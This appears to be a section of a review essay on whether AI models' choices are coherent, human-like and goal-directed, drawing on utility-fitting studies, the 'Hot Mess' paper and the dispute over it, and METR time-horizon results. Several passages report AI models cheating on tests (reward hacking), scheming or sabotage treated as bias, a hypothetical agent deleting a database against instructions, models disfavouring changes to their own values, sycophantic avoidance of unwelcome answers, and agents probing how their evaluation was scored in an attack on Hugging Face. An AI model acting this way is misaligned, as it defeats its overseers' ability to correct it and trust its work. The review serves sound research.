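Nayebi also gives a reason to expect some similarity between capable systems. If two agents have almost no regret on the same tests, and neither remembers more than those tests require, their memories must encode the same distinctions, though the labels may differ. He connects this to evidence that artificial networks and animal brains come to represent some things in similar ways as the networks learn more general tasks.

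The conditions are hard for a person and an AI to meet. People remember much that is irrelevant to any given task, and an AI agent may do work that no person has ever done. Even if the conditions held, the two would draw the same distinctions without having the same motives, just as a burglar and a security guard both have to know which doors are locked.

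## How coherent and how human-like present AI systems are

Theorems about competent agents can show what such an agent must know, but not how consistently today's AI models choose or how much their choices resemble ours. Researchers have tried to measure both. Some ask a model to choose between many pairs of options and check whether its choices are consistent with each other. Others give it the same problem dozens of times and check whether it makes the same mistakes each time. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other, so claims that AI is "coherent" or "incoherent" often conflict less than they seem to.

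### Whether a utility function fits models' choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time by answering "A" or "B". The outcomes came from a set of 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, since a model may favour whichever comes first.

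They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the choices. Because a model's answers vary between attempts, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a larger difference in utility gives a higher probability. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

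This kind of function fitted larger models better. They had more definite preferences, and the chance that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1% for the largest. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice among three options are circular.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested lotteries, because an agent could consistently rank outcomes that are certain and still violate independence. They compared a model's utility for a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, with the probability-weighted average of its utilities for the prizes. The difference was smaller in more capable models, including when the model had to work out the probabilities itself, as when one outcome was a party winning an election and the others were victories for particular candidates.

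These results are the best direct evidence that language models move towards expected utility maximisation as they improve. But they provide little evidence about completeness, the axiom that Thornley thinks capable agents could violate safely. Mazeika and colleagues measure completeness by how decisively a model chooses, which isn't quite what the axiom requires. An agent with a preferential gap would still have to answer "A" or "B", so the gap would look like a weak preference or indifference.

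A model's preferences can be consistent and still be unattractive. Mazeika and colleagues compared how models valued different numbers of lives and calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. GPT-4o may deny this preference if asked directly. Larger models also assigned lower utility to futures in which their own values had changed, but these futures were hypothetical, and no model resisted an actual change.

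Stating a preference has no consequences for a model, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models from ten companies start on whatever they chose. In one experiment, each model chose which of two questions to answer, and in another, it chose between two professional assignments from GDPval, a set of tasks published by OpenAI. In the experiment with questions, more capable models had fewer preference cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. The correlation between a model's score on an index of capability and the logarithm of its cycle rate was −0.67.

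Part of this trend comes from position bias. If a model always picks the first option and researchers randomise the order, its choices will look random and contain many cycles. When Wang and colleagues excluded the models with the strongest position bias, the correlation was −0.60 for the questions and −0.25 for the assignments, and the second figure could easily be due to chance. They prefer the figures for all the models, because an agent that always picks the first option is incoherent whatever the reason. This is fair, but some of the improvement may then come from models paying more attention to the options rather than from better-ordered values.

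Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utility functions to seven more models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5. The functions predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fitting, and at least 89% for every model and subject. So the finding that a utility function fits models' choices has held across different methods and a new generation of models. Newer models have long since replaced the GPT-4o-era ones that Mazeika and colleagues used, and most of the models in the 2026 studies now have successors too.

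### Where the choices stop fitting together

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that a utility function can fit a fixed set of choices even if the model's preferences don't extend sensibly to new ones. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and used Claude Opus 4.6 to write better and worse versions of each, producing "ladders" with seven rungs. Suppose one ladder runs from an endangered bird's extinction to its full recovery. A model that prefers the bird's partial recovery to a museum reopening should also prefer the bird's full recovery to the museum reopening.

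After checking the ladders for ambiguity, they kept 100 and compared every rung with 30 other outcomes, asking each question 20 times. If pₜ is how often the model chose rung t over a given outcome, the model passes only if:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

A single dip counts as a failure. Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5%, and the best, Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, passed 80.1% of the time. When Ajayi and colleagues had the models compare the rungs of a ladder directly, the models picked the better one about 97% of the time, so their choices were inconsistent by their own standards.

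Ajayi and colleagues also found no steady improvement with size. The pass rates for three sizes of GPT-5.4 were:

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning made more difference than size in the GPT-5.4 family, though it lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly higher than the largest GPT-5.4 model with reasoning.

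This result can be compatible with *Utility Engineering* because the ladder test is much harder to pass. *Utility Engineering* draws three outcomes at random from a list of 500, and these are often very different, so most comparisons between them are easy. On a ladder, neighbouring rungs are similar and the model has to get six steps in a row right. If it got each step right 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass only 0.92⁶ = 61% of the time. A model could easily have cycles in less than 1% of random triples and still fail 40% of the ladder comparisons.

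A high pass rate can also be misleading. A model that always chooses the bird, even when the bird goes extinct, has a flat line of seven 100% scores and passes. Ajayi and colleagues report that Opus 4.6's average results were notably flat, so part of its high score may come from comparisons in which the rung made no difference.

Some failures may also reflect preferential gaps, since a model with no preference between the bird and the museum might pick arbitrarily at several rungs. Ajayi and colleagues observe that models usually chose the same option nearly every time, but this may not show firm preferences, because they used a setting that makes a model give its most probable answer on each attempt. With that setting, even a slight leaning would look firm. Researchers could learn more by letting the model decline to choose, or by offering it a series of swaps.

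With reasoning on, the pass rates averaged 89% for outcomes about life and species, but only 39% for personal freedom and 43% for religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data. If so, a model's choices may be inconsistent for much the same reason as the votes of Condorcet's directors.

Models' price judgements have a similar problem. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) describes an audit of models that judge what someone else would want from a description of that person's tastes. If a model values a tent at $90 and a sleeping bag at $60 for a particular camper, it should also judge the tent to be worth $30 more when asked to compare the two. The audit found that the models' judgements under different prompts don't agree in this way. Because it tested estimates of another person's preferences, the audit is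 weaker evidence about the models' own preferences.

These studies support a modest version of the view that capable agents approach expected utility maximisation. Recent models are far more consistent than chance, and more capable models are usually more consistent, but even strong ones contradict themselves when the comparisons are close.

### Whether models fail in the same way each time

An agent could also be inconsistent by doing a task differently each time it tries. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether very capable AI will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal, or by behaving so erratically that it pursues no goal at all. They divide a model's average error into two parts:

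error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from their own average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

One version of this measure uses the Brier score, a standard way to grade predictions. Suppose a question has four options and the correct answer is A. We write A as (1, 0, 0, 0), B as (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. The error is the sum of the squared differences between the model's answer and the correct one, so answering B gives an error of (1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² = 2.

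| The model's answers over many attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, C or D at random | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A nine times in ten, otherwise B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

A model that always answers B has no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that guesses uniformly among four options has an average answer of (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). The squared distance from there to the right answer is (¾)² + 3 × (¼)² = 0.75, which is half of the model's total error. The other half is variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

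The third model in the table makes the same mistake whenever it errs, but its error-incoherence is 0.9. If a model gives either the right answer or one particular wrong answer to a question, its error-incoherence on that question equals its accuracy. So a high score shows that a model makes its mistakes on questions it often gets right, not that the mistakes differ from one another.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of models of different sizes. They used multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software problems from SWE-bench, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 attempts at each. Their main multiple-choice results use a different formula from the Brier score, but they report that both gave the same pattern.

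Hägele and colleagues' clearest result is that errors became more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so difficulty alone might explain this. To check, they split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although both groups were about equally accurate.

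Telling models to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence in most of them. Averaging several answers reduced it more, because averaging E independent answers divides the variance by E and doesn't change the bias. If the guessing model in the table averaged three guesses, its variance would fall from 0.75 to 0.25 and its error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.25. But an agent acting in the world often can't do this, because actions such as sending an email can't be averaged.

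The results on model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be more incoherent, but Hägele and colleagues say this trend is noisy. The Gemma 3 models followed a similar pattern on general knowledge, while Llama 3 did not show the increase on hard questions.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks ended up closer to that point, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

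The paper's last piece of evidence on intelligence is a small survey that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of its co-authors, published in 2023. Four people listed 60 AI models, animals, well-known humans and institutions. Five others ranked them by intelligence, and six more ranked them by how well their behaviour fits a single consistent set of goals. The entities that seemed more intelligent to one group tended to seem less coherent to the other. These rankings reflect the opinions of 11 people, and coherence in the survey meant something much broader than the share of error that comes from variance.

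### The dispute over "incoherence"

Critics soon objected to the paper's use of the word "incoherence". RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, argues that the paper defines the word technically but draws conclusions that depend on its ordinary meaning. By that definition, a model that rarely failed could be almost entirely "incoherent" if its few errors came from variance, and a broken model that gave the same answer to everything would be perfectly "coherent". A member of the paper's team agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The team revised its blog post, and both the post and the paper now refer to incoherence in errors.

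Sohl-Dickstein defends the paper's substance, saying he would still prefer a model whose rare errors come mostly from variance, because any wrong goal it pursued would be unlikely to persist over time or across copies. RobertM complains that the paper assumes AI won't scheme against its developers. Sohl-Dickstein replies that scheming would be measured as bias, since a schemer would consistently bring about an outcome its developers didn't want.

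The third model in the table shows the limits of this reply. An AI that sabotaged one attempt in ten at random, always in the same way, would score 0.9. Its sabotage would count as bias only if something in particular tasks made it fail them nearly every time.

RobertM also thinks the paper's abstract emphasises the wrong results on model size, because coherence stayed the same or increased with size in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein answers that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that two of the three kinds of evidence show errors becoming more incoherent as intelligence increases. But those two are the survey and the small networks, which least resemble the AI systems people worry about. The evidence supports his more careful claim that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors less incoherent.

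RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also disagree about the small networks. RobertM objects that a network that misses the target because it lacks skill isn't misaligned. Sohl-Dickstein doesn't see what distinction RobertM has in mind, but the difference between lacking skill and having a wrong goal matters for interpreting bias. A student who always confuses two formulas makes consistent mistakes without wanting the wrong answer, so a low error-incoherence score isn't evidence of a wrong goal.

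AI companies are trying hard to build systems that do long tasks reliably, and RobertM takes this as a reason to expect coherent agents. Sohl-Dickstein replies that this effort reduces errors of every kind, while he is asking what the remaining errors will look like. He also trusts trends measured in small systems more than thought experiments about superintelligence. Researchers have successfully used such trends to forecast how accurately larger models predict text, but it is much less certain that the trends can forecast what kind of mistakes those models will make.

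Another critic questions the result on reasoning length. A short argument may support only one or two of the options in a question, while a long one can support almost any of them. The questions would then make answers vary more after longer attempts, even if long reasoning didn't make models less consistent. This objection is about the cause of the link with length, so it could hold even though the link appeared in every kind of task and Sohl-Dickstein calls it extremely robust.

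A third critic argues that the measure counts different kinds of failure as one. Suppose the shop moving its orders to a new database tells its agent on Friday never to delete the old one, and the agent deletes it on Sunday. The agent may have lost track of the instruction among thousands of later messages. If the shop had put the warning only in a file, the agent might never have looked for it. Or the agent may have understood the warning and judged that freeing up space mattered more. The critic proposes repeating the warning just before the decision, which should prevent the first failure, and giving the agent an easy way to ask for more information, which should prevent the second. The critic expects most errors on long tasks to come from losing track of instructions, but hasn't run the experiment.

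In their revised post, Hägele and colleagues present the results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the coherent pursuit of goals nobody trained for. They think this makes it relatively more important to study reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Their tasks left little room for reward hacking because the right answers were clear. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tendency to pass tests by cheating is an example of the consistent errors they would still worry about.

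Hägele and colleagues found that models' failures on long tasks were often erratic, which is evidence against the strongest version of the view that capability leads to expected utility maximisation. It is much weaker evidence against the view that capability brings agency, because an agent can pursue a goal on every attempt and still fail unpredictably on some of them, as people do. The research was done in the summer of 2025, and developers have since replaced all the leading models it used.

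### How human the choices look

Consistent choices might still be unlike a person's, and inconsistent ones might be typically human. One test that bears on both concerns how models value money they would receive later. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different amount after a delay of between one month and five years. They compared two formulas for what a dollar is worth after n months:

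exponential: dⁿ

hyperbolic: 1 / (1 + kn)

GPT-4o's choices closely followed the hyperbolic curve, as people's choices tend to. Among the models whose answers were regular enough to analyse, the curve fitted the larger ones better.

Hyperbolic discounting can make an agent change its mind simply because time passes. With k at 0.1 per month, an agent will take $1,000 now over $1,080 next month, because $1,080 / 1.1 is about $982. Offered $1,000 in twelve months or $1,080 in thirteen, it values them at about $455 and $470 and plans to wait. A year later, it will prefer the $1,000. An exponential discounter never reverses a plan in this way. Mazeika and colleagues didn't observe such reversals, since one of their options was always immediate. But if the pattern is real, the models that became more consistent in ranking outcomes also became more human-like in a way that makes it harder to stick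 to a plan.

Evidence about risk is less informative. Wang and colleagues report that Buchanan and Foster (2026) found risk aversion in every model they tested in economic settings, though its degree varied widely. Most people dislike financial risk too, but so does an expected utility maximiser that values each extra dollar less than the last. Mazeika and colleagues also cite experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which models chose rationally in a few small tasks, such as allocating a budget. A model that chooses rationally in such tasks could be either human-like or quite alien elsewhere.

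Wang and colleagues found that models seem to avoid boring work. They let each model choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures to Celsius, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. At the same length of output, the models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, and the difference was larger in more capable models. They think developers are unlikely to have trained models to do this, because customers want AI to do tedious work. They take no position on whether the models experience anything.

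The models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. A model would choose such a question over an otherwise equally attractive one only about 14% of the time. Many people would sympathise, but an assistant that avoids giving bad news isn't very helpful. Wang and colleagues regard this as a hidden form of sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of the truth.

In other ways the models' choices are less human. Strong position bias is hard to explain by anything a person would want from a task. The models were also very similar to one another. When Wang and colleagues let 20 models write 20 essays each on any subject, another model classified 84% of the essays as contemplative, and the most common subjects were memory and attention. According to Wang and colleagues, Wenger and Kenett (2025) found that different models' responses are much more alike than different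 people's. Huang and colleagues (2026) found that models agree almost perfectly on the values they state, far more than people do, but often don't behave according to those values.

How similar the models' preferences were depended on the activities available to them. When Wang and colleagues gave them free time with a web browser and a command line, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often drew mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. The models also differed more in which professional assignments they preferred than in which questions they preferred.

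These results support the prediction that AI trained on human writing will acquire some human tendencies. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data also explains why models' preferences become more similar as the models improve. The results don't support the stronger claim that agents must be human-like, and they fit the view that AI agency can take unfamiliar forms. A model may discount the future much as a person does and still belong to a population far more uniform than any group of people. Wang and colleagues didn't give their tests to people, so their results don't show how large the difference is.

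### Whether models pursue goals over time

A model could rank outcomes consistently and do nothing to bring them about. Mazeika and colleagues therefore tested whether models value means for the sake of ends. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting points and two endings. Suppose one starting point leads to the good ending 70% of the time and the other does so 20% of the time. If the good ending is worth 1 and the bad one 0, an agent that cares only about endings should value the starting points at 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models came closer to this pattern. The pattern disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, so the models may have relied more on what they had learned about how the world works than on the probabilities they were given.

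In another test, models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility, as measured by their earlier choices, more than 60% of the time. With many paintings to choose from, this is much better than chance, but an agent that always maximised its utility would score 100%. The models also only had to state a choice, which takes far less persistence than carrying it out.

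Zhou and Ackerman give further reason to doubt that these preferences act as goals. After fitting utility functions to seven models, they tried to use the preferences as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect. People often try harder for an outcome they care about. The models may already have been doing their best, or may not have treated the incentives as real. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a model will work to bring about whatever it ranks highly.

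Long tasks are a better test of persistence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024.

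METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In May it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The measure therefore can no longer distinguish well between the most capable models.

Longer horizons are consistent with the finding that errors on long tasks are often erratic. Suppose a task has 100 steps, any mistake ruins it, and a model gets each step right 99.3% of the time. The model will finish about half its attempts, since 0.993¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.5. If it halves its rate of mistakes, it will finish about half its attempts at a 200-step task. Its horizon, measured as the task length at which it succeeds half the time, has doubled, but its remaining mistakes could be just as random as before.

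METR's results strongly support the view that more capable models are more agentic, in the limited sense that they can complete longer tasks. They don't show that a model has goals that outlast its task, because METR supplies a new goal each time. Wang and colleagues' free-time sessions come a little closer to testing this, since nobody told the models what to achieve. More capable models used their tools more and explored more subjects, but moving between subjects isn't a sign of a lasting goal, and sessions were limited to ten turns.

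Cases in which agents exceed their instructions give different evidence, because they show what agents will do to succeed when nobody has specified the method. In its August 2026 report on the attack on Hugging Face, METR judged that the agents seemed motivated mainly by understanding how their evaluation was scored, rather than by stealing the answers. This goal is connected to their task, so it doesn't require a lasting wish for power or survival, but it would also fit agents that had learned in training to care about high scores on every task.
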